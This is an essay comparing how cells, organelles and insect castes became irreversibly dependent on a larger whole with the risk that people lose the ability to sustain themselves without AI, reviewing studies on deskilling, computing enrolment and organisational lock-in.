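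Evolution does sometimes make parts unnecessary. Fish that have lived in dark caves for many generations have lost their eyes and the light-sensitive cells in them. The genes those cells would have carried still pass through the fish's eggs and sperm, so no cell lineage is worse off. The ant *Teleutomyrmex schneideri* is a closer comparison to AI replacing human workers, because an outside substitute has replaced an entire caste. It lives in the nests of another ant species, whose workers feed it, and no longer produces workers of its own. Again, the missing workers' genes survive through the queens.

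Unrelated partners have more to lose when they are no longer needed, because they leave no relatives in the cell to carry on their genes. This happened to mitochondria in the few single-celled lineages that lost them after they stopped needing them. It may be the closest biological parallel to replacing people with AI, but it is rare and happened over a very long time. In all these cases, the organism gradually stopped making or keeping a part, and was not left with a large population of healthy but unnecessary parts that had their own needs.

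People whose work AI took over within a decade or two would still be alive and have interests of their own. Pensioners are probably a better guide to their prospects than any cell. In rich democracies, pensioners do little paid work, but governments hesitate to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. They also have the support of working people, who pay for those pensions and expect to claim one eventually. If the economy needed hardly any workers, people without work would have to rely much more on their votes, or on owning part of the AI.

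## How parts lose the ability to reproduce alone

A part can still depend on the whole after the whole no longer depends on it. People whose work AI had taken over would still rely on the economy for food, electricity and medicine. In some partnerships between cells, one partner has become permanently dependent on the other because it lost the genes for living alone.

Biologists call a part obligately dependent when it can no longer survive or reproduce outside the whole. The dependence of *Volvox*'s swimming cells on their colony is easier to reverse, since losing the gene *regA* is enough to let them reproduce again. Bacteria that live inside other cells have often lost hundreds or thousands of genes, which no single mutation could restore.

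### From partner to dependant

The loss usually happens in stages. Two organisms start living together, and one supplies something that the other used to make for itself. Mutations that damage the second organism's ability to make it then do little harm, so selection no longer removes them, which biologists call relaxed selection. The damaged genes decay and eventually disappear, and after enough losses the organism cannot live without its partner.

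The bacterium that causes leprosy seems to be partway through this process. It lives inside immune cells, and *Interactions in the microbiome* reports that its genome contains more than 1,000 pseudogenes, which are genes that no longer work. Some of them used to help the bacterium respire and break down food.

The bacterium *Buchnera* and its aphid hosts cannot reproduce without each other, according to *Reductive evolution in bacteria* (Wixon, 2001). *Buchnera* is an endosymbiont, which means it lives inside its host's cells. Aphids feed on plant sap, which lacks several amino acids that animals need, and *Buchnera* makes those amino acids. Mothers pass the bacterium to their offspring through their eggs.

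*Escherichia coli*, a free-living relative of *Buchnera*, has a genome of about 4.6 million DNA letters with roughly 4,300 genes for proteins. *Host-specific co-evolution likely driven by diet in Buchnera aphidicola* compares the *Buchnera* of several aphids. The *Buchnera* in the Russian wheat aphid has 636,266 letters and 578 genes for proteins. The *Buchnera* in the aphid *Cinara cedri* has only 416,380 letters and 366 genes for proteins, both less than a tenth of *E. coli*'s totals.

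Different lineages have kept different genes. *Comparative genomics of the primary endosymbiont Buchnera aphidicola in aphid hosts* found 684 genes across 72 types of *Buchnera*, but only 256 that they all shared.

Bacteria that have lived in insects for longer tend to have smaller genomes. *Dynamics of Insect–Microbiome Interaction Influence Host and Microbial Symbiont* dates the partnership between aphids and *Buchnera* to about 200 million years ago. It also reports that *Serratia* bacteria living in aphids have genomes of 0.65 to 1.76 million DNA letters, while their free-living relatives have more than 5 million. But *Twenty-nine newly sequenced genomes and a comprehensive genome dataset* notes that insect endosymbionts like *Buchnera* lose many genes early and often change little afterwards.

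### Why small populations keep harmful mutations

Relaxed selection explains why useless genes disappear. But endosymbionts can also lose genes that would still help them, because chance can outweigh selection in their small populations. An aphid mother passes only a small sample of her *Buchnera* to each offspring, and that sample may leave out the fittest bacteria.

A standard formula from population genetics shows how much population size matters. Suppose a mutation reduces a cell's fitness by a fraction *s* in an asexual population of *N* cells. The chance that one mutant's descendants will eventually replace everyone else is about

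chance of taking over = (e^(2*s*) − 1) / (e^(2*Ns*) − 1)

where e is about 2.718. If the mutation had no effect, the chance would be 1/*N*. In a population of 10, a mutation that costs 1 per cent has a 9.1 per cent chance of taking over, almost as good as the 10 per cent chance of a harmless one. In a population of 1,000, its chance is about one in 24 billion.

*The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) describes two laboratory experiments that show the difference between losing genes by chance and losing them through selection. In one, researchers restarted the population each day from a single *Salmonella* cell, and the bacteria lost many genes, often to their own harm. In the other, researchers restarted each day's population from about five million *E. coli* cells. These bacteria also lost genes, but one large deletion arose separately in all 12 lines and gave the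 cells an advantage of about 1 per cent.

Such damage is harder to repair without sex. A sexual animal can inherit a working copy of one gene from its mother and a working copy of another from its father, so some offspring carry fewer harmful mutations than either parent. Bacteria do not reproduce sexually, but free-living ones can pick up genes from other bacteria. *Buchnera* has little opportunity to do this because it lives inside aphid cells, so once all the *Buchnera* in a line of aphids have lost a gene, they are unlikely to regain it.

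### How mitochondria lost genes to the nucleus

Mitochondria also lost genes, but many of those genes still work because they moved to the host cell's nucleus. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion had genes for thousands of proteins. By the time of the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes, about 1.8 billion years ago, most of these genes were gone from the mitochondrial genome. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* infers that the genome still encoded at least 69 proteins.

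Human mitochondria encode only 13 of their own proteins. *Mitonuclear Interactions in the Maintenance of Mitochondrial Integrity* puts the number of different proteins in mitochondria at about 1,400, so the nucleus encodes roughly 99 per cent of them. The cell makes these proteins outside the mitochondrion, which imports them by at least five routes.

For a gene to move to the nucleus, a mitochondrion must break down and release DNA, some of which must end up in the nucleus. The cell then has two copies of the gene. The new copy is useless until the cell can switch it on and its protein carries a targeting signal, a section that the mitochondrion's import machinery recognises. After that, the cell can lose either copy without harm. If the nuclear copy breaks, the mitochondrion still has its own, and another transfer may follow later. If the mitochondrial copy disappears, the mitochondrion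 depends on the nucleus for that protein.

Genes that have moved from mitochondria to the nucleus rarely move back. Most cells have many mitochondria and can survive if one bursts, but a cell whose only nucleus bursts will die, along with any mitochondria that might have taken up its DNA. Nuclear genes also benefit from sexual reproduction, which helps selection remove harmful mutations. Some nuclear DNA does enter mitochondria, especially in plants, but it seldom restores a lost gene.

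Mitochondrial gene loss has slowed or stopped in some lineages and continues in others. *The Effects of Rapid Mitochondrial Gene Loss on Organellar Proteomes* reports that most animals have kept the same 37 mitochondrial genes since before the Cambrian explosion, more than 500 million years ago. Most of these genes produce RNA that helps make the proteins encoded by the rest. Flowering plants are still losing mitochondrial genes, and the number that code for proteins ranges from 19 to 41 across species. In some organisms that live without oxygen, the structures descended from mitochondria have no genome, according to *Single-Cell Genomics Reveals the Divergent Mitochondrial Genomes of Retaria (Foraminifera and Radiolaria)*.

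It is less clear why most mitochondria keep any genes. *MitoCOGs* found that the genes present in every mitochondrial genome it examined encode parts of the machinery that releases energy. One hypothesis is that each mitochondrion needs these genes close by to quickly adjust its production of those parts to its own chemical state.

### An organelle that its host can still lose

In 2024 Coale and colleagues identified an organelle, the nitroplast, that seems to be at an earlier stage. It lives in the single-celled marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* and descends from a cyanobacterium, a photosynthetic bacterium. It converts nitrogen from the air into compounds the alga can use.

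The alga and the nitroplast have evolved together for about 91 million years. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* explains that each alga has exactly one nitroplast, which divides in step with it. The nitroplast has lost its genes for photosynthesis and depends on the alga for carbon, but it has kept a complete set of genes for fixing nitrogen. It also imports many proteins encoded by the alga's nucleus, a main reason *Living together* counts it as a true organelle. *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A* notes that the evidence comes from only one of up to eight proposed lineages of these bacteria.

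But the alga can live without its nitroplast, which it sometimes loses when researchers provide nitrogen compounds in the laboratory. Nobody has managed to grow the nitroplast alone.

| | Nitroplast | *Buchnera* | Human mitochondrion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it supplies | Nitrogen compounds | Amino acids | Most of the cell's energy |
| Time with its host's lineage | About 91 million years | Perhaps 200 million years | More than 1.8 billion years |
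| Genome, in DNA letters | About 1.4 million | About 0.4 to 0.6 million | About 17,000 |
| Can it live alone? | Apparently not | No | No |
| Can the host live without it? | Yes, if given nitrogen compounds | It cannot reproduce | No |

The nitroplast has a bigger genome than *Buchnera* but appears to import far more from its host, so genome size is only a rough guide to dependence. A partner that has lost few genes may still be unable to live without its host if those genes were essential for living alone.

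### When losing a gene pays at once

Microbes can become dependent on other organisms even when they live freely and in large populations. Morris and colleagues proposed the Black Queen hypothesis, which holds that this dependence can evolve because giving up a function saves resources immediately. The hypothesis is named after the queen of spades, which players try to avoid holding in the card game Hearts.

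Their main example is *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthetic organism in the sea. Sunlight produces hydrogen peroxide in seawater, and in sterile seawater enough can build up within hours to kill *Prochlorococcus*. Many other microbes make an enzyme that destroys peroxide. *Prochlorococcus* lacks the gene for this enzyme, although its ancestors probably had it. It survives because other microbes remove peroxide from the water around it. Peroxide passes easily through cell membranes, so a microbe that destroys the peroxide inside itself also lowers the level outside.

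The enzyme contains iron, which is scarce in much of the ocean. Morris and colleagues estimate that doing without it reduces a cell's need for iron by about 0.2 per cent. In their model, a mutant without the gene spreads if

*B* > *C*

where *B* is the proportion of the scarce resource that it saves and *C* is the proportion by which its growth falls because it has too little protection. For a mutant that would die without its neighbours, *C* is simply the fraction of the necessary protection that they fail to provide. With a saving of 0.2 per cent, losing the gene pays as long as the neighbours provide more than 99.8 per cent of the protection.

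Even with such a small saving, the descendants of one mutant could make up 99 per cent of the world's *Prochlorococcus* in less than 125 years, if iron limits growth and the cells double once a day. Selection would favour the mutants throughout, even as their spread made the species dependent on other organisms. Selection responds only to present conditions, so the risk of losing those helpers later would not stop the mutants from spreading.

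If too many microbes stop removing peroxide, it builds up, and losing the gene is no longer an advantage. Some helpers therefore remain, though they may be a small minority. For example, less than 1 per cent of the cyanobacteria in the oceans fix nitrogen. Each loss also makes the next one slightly more beneficial. Saving one unit cuts a budget of 100 units by 1 per cent, but a budget of 50 by 2 per cent.

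The helpers may lose nothing, because they remove peroxide to protect themselves and some feed on carbon that *Prochlorococcus* produces. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* stresses that this kind of dependence can exist without either side having evolved to help the other.

*Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* later reported that competing photosynthetic microbes also remove peroxide, which the original account credited to bacteria that feed on other organisms' carbon. In 2026, *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* tested *E. coli* mutants that could not make an amino acid for themselves. Normal neighbours leaked so little that the mutants grew poorly, especially when they clustered together and used up the supply. The mutants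 gained an advantage only when the researchers added amino acids or when leakage passed a threshold, so losing a function helps immediately only if a substitute is already plentiful.

### Ratchets in groups of cells

Cells in a multicellular group can become dependent in a similar way, because the group changes which mutations are harmful. In *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), Libby and Ratcliff proposed that cells evolve traits that increasingly tie them to group life. The process is a ratchet in that each step makes a return to independent life less likely.

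Suppose that ten mutations spread through a multicellular lineage. Each is harmless in the group but reduces the fitness of a lone cell by 5 per cent. If the effects multiply, a cell that leaves the group has

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60 per cent of its former fitness. If it competed with a cell of the old single-celled type, the old type's descendants would outnumber its own by about 170 to 1 after ten generations. To recover 90 per cent of its former fitness, the lineage would have to reverse eight of the ten mutations. While the cells live in groups, reversing any of them brings no benefit.

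A ratchet can work in fewer than ten steps. In one experiment, yeast that grew in clusters had about 10 per cent lower fitness than single cells when nothing favoured clusters. Two mutations like those in the example would roughly cancel that advantage, and a third would make single cells less fit than clusters.

*Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* (Libby, Conlin and colleagues, 2016) models two kinds of ratchet. In one, mutations that improve a cell's fitness in a group lower its fitness outside the group, so any cell that goes back to living alone does badly. In the other, mutations make a cell less likely to go back, for instance by deleting a gene it needs to live alone.

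In the model, cells faced conditions that favoured groups and then conditions that favoured single cells. Without the first kind of ratchet, single cells soon took over after the change. The ratchet delayed this takeover, and the delay was longer the more time the cells had already spent in groups. In some simulations, single cells became so unfit that groups persisted even in conditions that had once favoured single cells. But when single cells began with a 50 per cent advantage instead of 10 per cent, the ratchet made no difference within the simulated period.

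The second kind of ratchet can evolve because producing single cells is wasteful while conditions favour groups. In the simulations, the chance that a cell switched form when it divided fell from one in ten to about one in a thousand. Each kind of ratchet also helped the other to evolve. Once single cells do worse, selection acts more strongly against switching. A lineage that switches less often also spends more time in groups, where it can acquire further mutations that harm single cells.

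The model assumes that mutations which help cells in groups harm them outside groups, and experiments are needed to find out how common such mutations are. Not every multicellular organism benefits from a ratchet that ties its cells to the group. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* needs its single-celled stage to colonise new places, so such mutations would harm it.

### Tests in snowflake yeast

Snowflake yeast is the best organism in which to look for ratchets forming, because researchers can start with single cells and freeze samples from every stage. One mutation, the loss of the gene *ACE2*, stops daughter cells from separating, so they form clusters. Researchers select for clusters by keeping the yeast that sinks fastest.

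At first the change is easy to reverse. Evobites' *Beer, snowflakes, and the origins of life* (2019) describes an experiment in which María Rebolleda-Gómez and Michael Travisano grew snowflake yeast on solid plates, where large clusters are at a disadvantage. After four days nearly all of it had become single-celled, and it did not form clusters again on the plates. But *Historical effects during experimental evolution* (2025) reports that some yeast that had become single-celled again quickly re-evolved clusters when researchers selected for sinking.

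Longer experiments have produced much larger clusters. Bozdag started the main one in 2018 and reports that it has run for more than 1,500 days, or about 7,500 generations. Within 600 days, five populations had evolved clusters that were visible to the naked eye and averaged about 300,000 cells.

*Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (Tong, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reports that all ten yeast populations also doubled their genomes. Cells with four sets of chromosomes instead of two became common within 50 days and persisted for the next 950. Laboratory yeast with four sets usually returns to two within a few hundred generations, so this persistence looked like a ratchet.

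Tong and colleagues tested this by taking yeast from day 1,000 and growing 40 populations on solid plates, where smaller clusters do better. After 70 days, 22 of the populations had lost chromosomes, and nine were back to roughly two sets. Continued selection for large clusters had therefore preserved the doubled genome. Some large-clustered strains also spontaneously lost the ability to form visible clusters. Of 25 such strains, 24 had changed their chromosome numbers, usually by gaining or losing copies of only one or two chromosomes.

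Most of the 40 populations evolved smaller clusters, but this does not show how easily they could have become single cells. The experimenters had deleted both copies of *ACE2* from the starting yeast, so the populations could not revert by the simplest route.

Even in the largest clusters, cells still reproduce. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* found that the cells' metabolism makes the surrounding liquid flow, carrying food into the cluster. A roughly constant proportion of cells keeps dividing as the cluster grows. Bozdag says that the yeast's adaptations to group life have made it less fit as single cells, but also that researchers are still investigating this. Measuring how fit the cells are on their own is what is most needed to test the ratchet hypothesis.

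Clusters may also persist without benefiting directly from their size. In 2026, *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* reported that losing *ACE2* was neither helpful nor harmful by itself in the conditions it tested. In yeast that also lacked *CLN3*, a gene that helps start cell division, clusters outcompeted single cells even though nobody selected for size. The loss of *ACE2* helped these cells resume growth after a period without food, and the clusters were a side effect. Such a side effect could keep cells together long enough for a ratchet to begin.

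### Lineages that went back and lineages that never did

Natural lineages provide evidence over longer periods. Baker's yeast returned to single-celled life from fungal ancestors that grew as many-celled threads. Many Origins' *The Trap* (2026) gives another example, the desert cyanobacterium *Gloeocapsopsis*, which lives as single cells but still has genes that its ancestors used to connect cells into filaments. No animal or land plant is known to have returned to living freely as single cells. Contagious cancers come closest, but they still need an animal's body to live in.

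Some social insects have also reversed. *Social complexity in bees is not sufficient to explain lack of reversions* reports that halictine bees, or sweat bees, evolved social life three times and lost it as many as twelve times. Some thrips and aphids have lost their soldiers. But ants, termites, vespid wasps and the group that includes honeybees and bumblebees have never returned to solitary life, although all became social more than 65 million years ago.

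In the early 1970s E. O. Wilson suggested that social insects may reach a "point of no return" as their adaptations to colony life accumulate. In 2018 Jacobus Boomsma and Richard Gawne argued more precisely that the change becomes irreversible when queens and workers have different bodies and every worker is committed to remaining unmated for life. Ants, honeybees and their close relatives, some wasps and the more specialised termites meet this standard. Sweat bees mostly do not, because many of their workers could still mate and nest alone. Boomsma has since extended the idea to other transitions, as *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* explains. On this view, a body originates when some of its cells become irreversibly committed to supporting the others, and an organelle originates when its host entirely encloses it and the two reproduce together.

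Fixed castes would make return difficult because a solitary descendant would need the abilities of both a queen and a worker in one animal.

But a lineage that has never gone back may still be able to. Allodapine bees became social more than 40 million years ago and have not returned to solitary life either, even though their colonies are tiny and nearly all the females can nest and reproduce alone. They probably remain social because it still benefits them, much as the yeast in Tong and colleagues' experiment kept its doubled genome while large clusters had an advantage. The species with fixed castes are also among the oldest social insects, so the effect of castes is hard to separate from that of time.

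Ants are the strongest evidence for a point of no return. Queens of many species still start their colonies alone, so they have kept more of a solitary insect's abilities than honeybee queens have. Yet none of the thousands of known ant species is solitary, not even *Teleutomyrmex*, which has lost its workers.

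## Whether people could lose the ability to sustain themselves without AI

Ants and honeybees have lived in colonies for tens of millions of years, whereas ChatGPT appeared only in 2022. It is too early to look for a point of no return in people's dependence on AI, but researchers can already look for the kinds of loss that might lead to one.

A society can continue only if its members have children, pass on skills and knowledge, and keep farms, power stations and governments running. AI could weaken any one of these without affecting the others. The test for each is whether a large group of people could manage it without AI, not whether one person could manage alone. By Carmel's account, city dwellers have been unable to live outside society for thousands of years, so AI did not cause their dependence on it.

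### Having children

People have no equivalent of worker sterility. Using AI does not stop anyone from having children, and parents do not need AI to raise them.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?* (2024), by the evolutionary biologist Robert Brooks, considers subtler effects. According to SciTechDaily, Brooks concluded that AI's effects on who has children, and therefore on human genes, will probably be small compared with its effects on culture and on people's lives and happiness. He also warned that evolution is hard to predict even in organisms under controlled conditions. The headline of his own popular account in Live Science, *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, is more alarming than his conclusion supports.

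AI could most plausibly affect birth rates through companions, chatbots that play a romantic partner. A Wheatley Institute survey report found that 15 per cent of young American adults who were dating, engaged or married regularly used one. It also cites a Gallup survey in which 10 per cent of people aged 18 to 28 used one at least once a month. Strong attachment seems to be less common. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 per cent of people aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no age group had a higher rate.

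Frequent users of AI companions tended to have less stable relationships and communicate less well with their partners, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Study Reveals AI Romantic Companions Impact on Young Adults' Relationships* (2026). But people in unhappy relationships may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, and the correlation provides no evidence about births. The Wheatley Institute researchers write that very little is known about how these technologies affect dating and marriage.

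Even a large fall in births caused by AI companions would not make people dependent on AI. Suppose 15 per cent of young adults had half as many children because of AI companions. Births would fall by 7.5 per cent, which would strain pension systems, but parents could still raise children without AI as well as they can now. Any inherited tendency to prefer chatbots to having children would also become rarer over many generations, because people who chose a chatbot over a family, unlike sterile worker bees, would not usually be raising relatives instead.

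### Doctors who stop using AI

The evidence on skills is more substantial, and some of the best comes from colonoscopy. Doctors search live video of the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied only colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The 19 doctors involved were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each (Zhou 2025). They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, but in only 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The fall surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, and he suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the software (Rogelberg 2025).

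The proportions of men and women, and of patients who were sedated, differed between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for this but did not report how long doctors spent looking, and other differences may remain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, adds that the season or a longer trend might explain the decline. It found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI.

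A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
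|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by 7 per cent, with a margin of error from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. The Polish study estimated a 31 per cent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian data are hard to reconcile with a loss that large but do not rule out a smaller one. The results for less experienced doctors are more uncertain, because three of the seven performed no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

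*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 4,712 patients over three years at a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI.

Two of the three studies found no loss of skill. But all three followed doctors who had already learned to do colonoscopies without AI, so the results don't show what would happen to doctors who had used it from the start of their training.

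### Students who learn with AI

Research on students comes closer to answering that question. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that gave nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot earned practice grades 48 per cent higher than pupils without AI, but once they lost access, they scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had it. Pupils who used a version designed to protect learning earned practice grades 127 per cent higher than those without AI, and most of the later harm disappeared.

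AI use can harm people's unaided performance within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which adults solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without help. People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the last three, compared with 74 per cent for the others. This gap probably overstated the effect, because weak participants could use AI to pass the check meant to exclude them. In a second experiment, the researchers tested everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank, with AI users solving 71 per cent and the others 77 per cent.

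In that second experiment, participants who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. But nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, and participants with AI chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for answers may have been less motivated.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most students who used AI asked it for explanations or otherwise worked alongside it. The few who had it write for them submitted better essays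 at first, but the essays they wrote without it a week later were no better than those of students who had never been allowed to use it.

The time limit may explain much of the difference. Students in this experiment could not leave early when AI sped up their work, so they spent the time they saved on reading, whereas students doing ordinary homework can stop sooner.

Some students seem to be using chatbots to do their maths problems for them. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they must solve by moving parts of a diagram. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems, by 27 per cent in college and 31 per cent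 in high school. The change was small in middle school and absent among ten-year-olds. Students taking college placement tests also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised.

On supervised tests, the odds that college students answered a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. A student who would once have got 80 per cent right would now get about 75 per cent. The margin of error is wide, from 2 to 44 per cent, and the researchers could not see whether anyone had used AI. But it is hard to think of another cause that would affect only word problems, which are easier to paste into a chatbot than graphs.

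People can notice that they are losing a skill by relying on AI, and respond. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that Rismanchian used ChatGPT for several months to polish the English in his papers, but stopped when he realised he was losing his ability to write. He still uses AI to code.

### Fewer students of computing

A society can lose a skill without any expert getting worse at it, if experts retire and nobody replaces them. In the early stage, people stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. This makes automation more likely. Bacteria don't lose abilities this way because they can't make forecasts, but people may give up a skill because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

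Computer science in the United States may be an example. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that enrolment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4 per cent at four-year colleges, 12.3 per cent at two-year colleges and 10.4 per cent among graduate students. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 per cent. National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of students who started a bachelor's degree in computing in 2024 were still studying the next autumn, the lowest figure among the ten largest fields.

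The fall followed a boom. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports that four-year programmes had 148,886 students in 2018, 232,539 in 2024 and 206,442 in 2025. A further fall of 12.4 per cent would leave about 181,000, still a fifth more than in 2018.

MarketWatch attributes the reversal partly to students' belief that AI would take over coding and partly to job cuts at technology companies. But a column in Jewish World Review argues that graduates' poor job prospects are largely not due to AI, and partly blames excessive hiring during the pandemic. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that new enrolments had fallen at every level, but attributes some of the larger drop in total enrolment to visa problems and the graduation of unusually large year groups.

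Some students have also moved to related subjects. The National Student Clearinghouse counted nearly 80,000 students in data science and data analytics by autumn 2025.

UCLA Faculty Association's *The Slide* (2026) quotes a newspaper report that computer science enrolment fell across the University of California in 2025, except at San Diego, the only campus with a degree in AI. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes professors who are busier than ever because psychologists, musicians and others want to learn about AI.

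The decline in computing enrolment is consistent with anticipatory disinvestment, but it is not yet a loss of ability. The decline may also correct itself. The head of one computing college told MarketWatch that falling enrolment could eventually cause a shortage of graduates, which would create more jobs for them. This correction would fail if AI filled the shortage first.

### Why organisations might find it hard to go back

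An organisation can become dependent on AI through a series of steps that each make sense. Suppose a tax office gives AI the job of checking returns. Its inspectors leave or move to other work. The office redesigns its forms for software, and accountants redesign theirs to match. Because checking now takes little labour, legislators write more complicated tax rules, which no reasonable number of inspectors could apply. Human inspection becomes impossible without anyone planning it, just as mutations in snowflake yeast can make living alone harder without spreading for that reason.

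Such steps raise the cost of going back. Suppose a company replaces a department that cost £3 million a year with AI that costs £1 million a year. If going back were free, the company would rebuild the department once the AI, including its mistakes, cost more than £3 million a year. But if rebuilding would cost £8 million and managers want to recover that within four years, they will keep the AI until it costs £5 million a year. If rebuilding comes to cost £20 million, they will keep the AI until it costs £8 million a year.

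Individuals may also find it hard to opt out. Kulveit and colleagues expect that as more of culture passes through AI, people who avoid it will miss more of what others are doing. They compare this to how people already need lawyers to deal with the courts. They also fear that an economy geared to AI would let vital infrastructure decay. That would be the most serious form of lock-in, because people would have no working system to return to.

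So far, organisations have been able to reverse their decisions to use AI. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tried AI for three months and found adenomas in 40.1 per cent of patients with it and 41.8 per cent without, so the unit stopped using it. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, but began recruiting people again in 2025 after its chief executive acknowledged that quality had suffered. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts that same year after an AI voice system failed to reduce its staff's workload as expected. All three reversals came soon after adoption, when experienced people were still easy to find, so they are poor evidence of what an organisation could do after twenty years of using AI.

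Critical services can prepare by keeping a way to work by hand. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers that controlled the grid. Engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches manually. They could do this because the grid still had manual switches and people still knew how to use them. For similar reasons, American aviation regulators have encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

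Practice of this kind costs money and usually brings no visible benefit, so a company that competes on price will be tempted to drop it. A rule that applies to every company removes that temptation, at least within one country.

### What people can relearn

People can relearn a lost skill from written records, but *Buchnera* has no such record of the genes its ancestors lost. The United States Navy stopped training officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, because satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. It brought the training back about a decade later, partly because an enemy could interfere with the satellites. The Navy still had the tables, the textbooks and older officers who had learned the method.

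Relearning is harder when the records are poor. When the United States decided to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads, it found that it could no longer make a material code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who had worked on it had retired or left. Engineers eventually made the material again, but this took years and cost tens of millions of dollars.

How quickly people could recover a lost skill depends on how long they have gone without training anyone in it, as well as on what records survive. Suppose 1,000 engineers can run a power grid without AI, a tenth of them leave each year, and nobody new is trained. After ten years 349 remain, and after thirty years 42. If each engineer can then train two others in a four-year course, and nobody else leaves, the 349 can restore the original number in one course. The 42 need three courses, or twelve years,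 which is quick compared with the evolution of a lost gene but a long time for people to go without electricity.

If AI designs a process and then revises it thousands of times, there may be no earlier human version to restore. Where human methods do survive, they may not work at the scale needed. Farmers know how to grow food without synthetic fertiliser, but roughly half of the world's people depend on food grown with it, so giving it up suddenly would be disastrous. An economy that had grown much larger or more complicated with AI could be in the same position, even if every old skill had been written down.

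For now, AI's dependence on human work helps protect people's ability to sustain themselves without it. AI models run on chips that fail and have to be replaced, in data centres that need electricity, cooling and repairs. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and people mine the metals, build the factories and maintain the power lines. AI could not keep itself running if these people all stopped work. While AI depends on their work, people have to keep many of the skills that a society without AI would need.

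This safeguard covers only the work that AI needs people to do. Data centres need electricians, for example, but not people who can read an X-ray or draft a contract unaided. The safeguard would also weaken if robots could do the physical work.

### How to tell whether people could still go back

The most direct test of an organisation's dependence on AI is to turn the AI off for a while. A hospital, tax office or power company could work without AI for a day, then for a week, and record how much of its normal work it completed. Repeating this every year would show whether the organisation was becoming more dependent, which can't be determined from its spending on AI or the number of tasks it has automated.

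Most large organisations would probably manage if they lost AI today, though with some disruption. They ran without generative AI in 2022, and most of the people who worked for them then are still of working age. That advantage will shrink every year as those people retire, unless their successors learn to do the same work without AI.

A failed exercise would not prove that return was impossible, because an organisation could keep using AI while it trained people to replace it. The twelve years in the power grid example would then be expensive but survivable. If the AI failed suddenly, or people had an urgent reason to switch it off, they would have to replace it before their stores of food, fuel and medicine ran out. Return is impracticable in an emergency if rebuilding a vital service takes longer than people can live without it, and impracticable altogether if they could not rebuild the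 service even with years to prepare and AI still running.

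## What decides which partner ends up in control

People who could no longer manage without AI might still control it. A human cell and its mitochondria would die without each other, but the cell mostly controls how the mitochondria grow, divide and reach the next generation. So mutual dependence doesn't determine which partner controls the other. In the partnerships biologists have studied, that depends more on which partner can replace the other and which controls the other's reproduction.

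### Why the bacterium became the subordinate partner

The bacterium that became the mitochondrion could live alone and was probably no simpler than the archaeon that became its host. But it ended up inside the host, and one host could hold many bacteria. The host could therefore survive the death of one bacterium, but all the bacteria inside it died if the host did.

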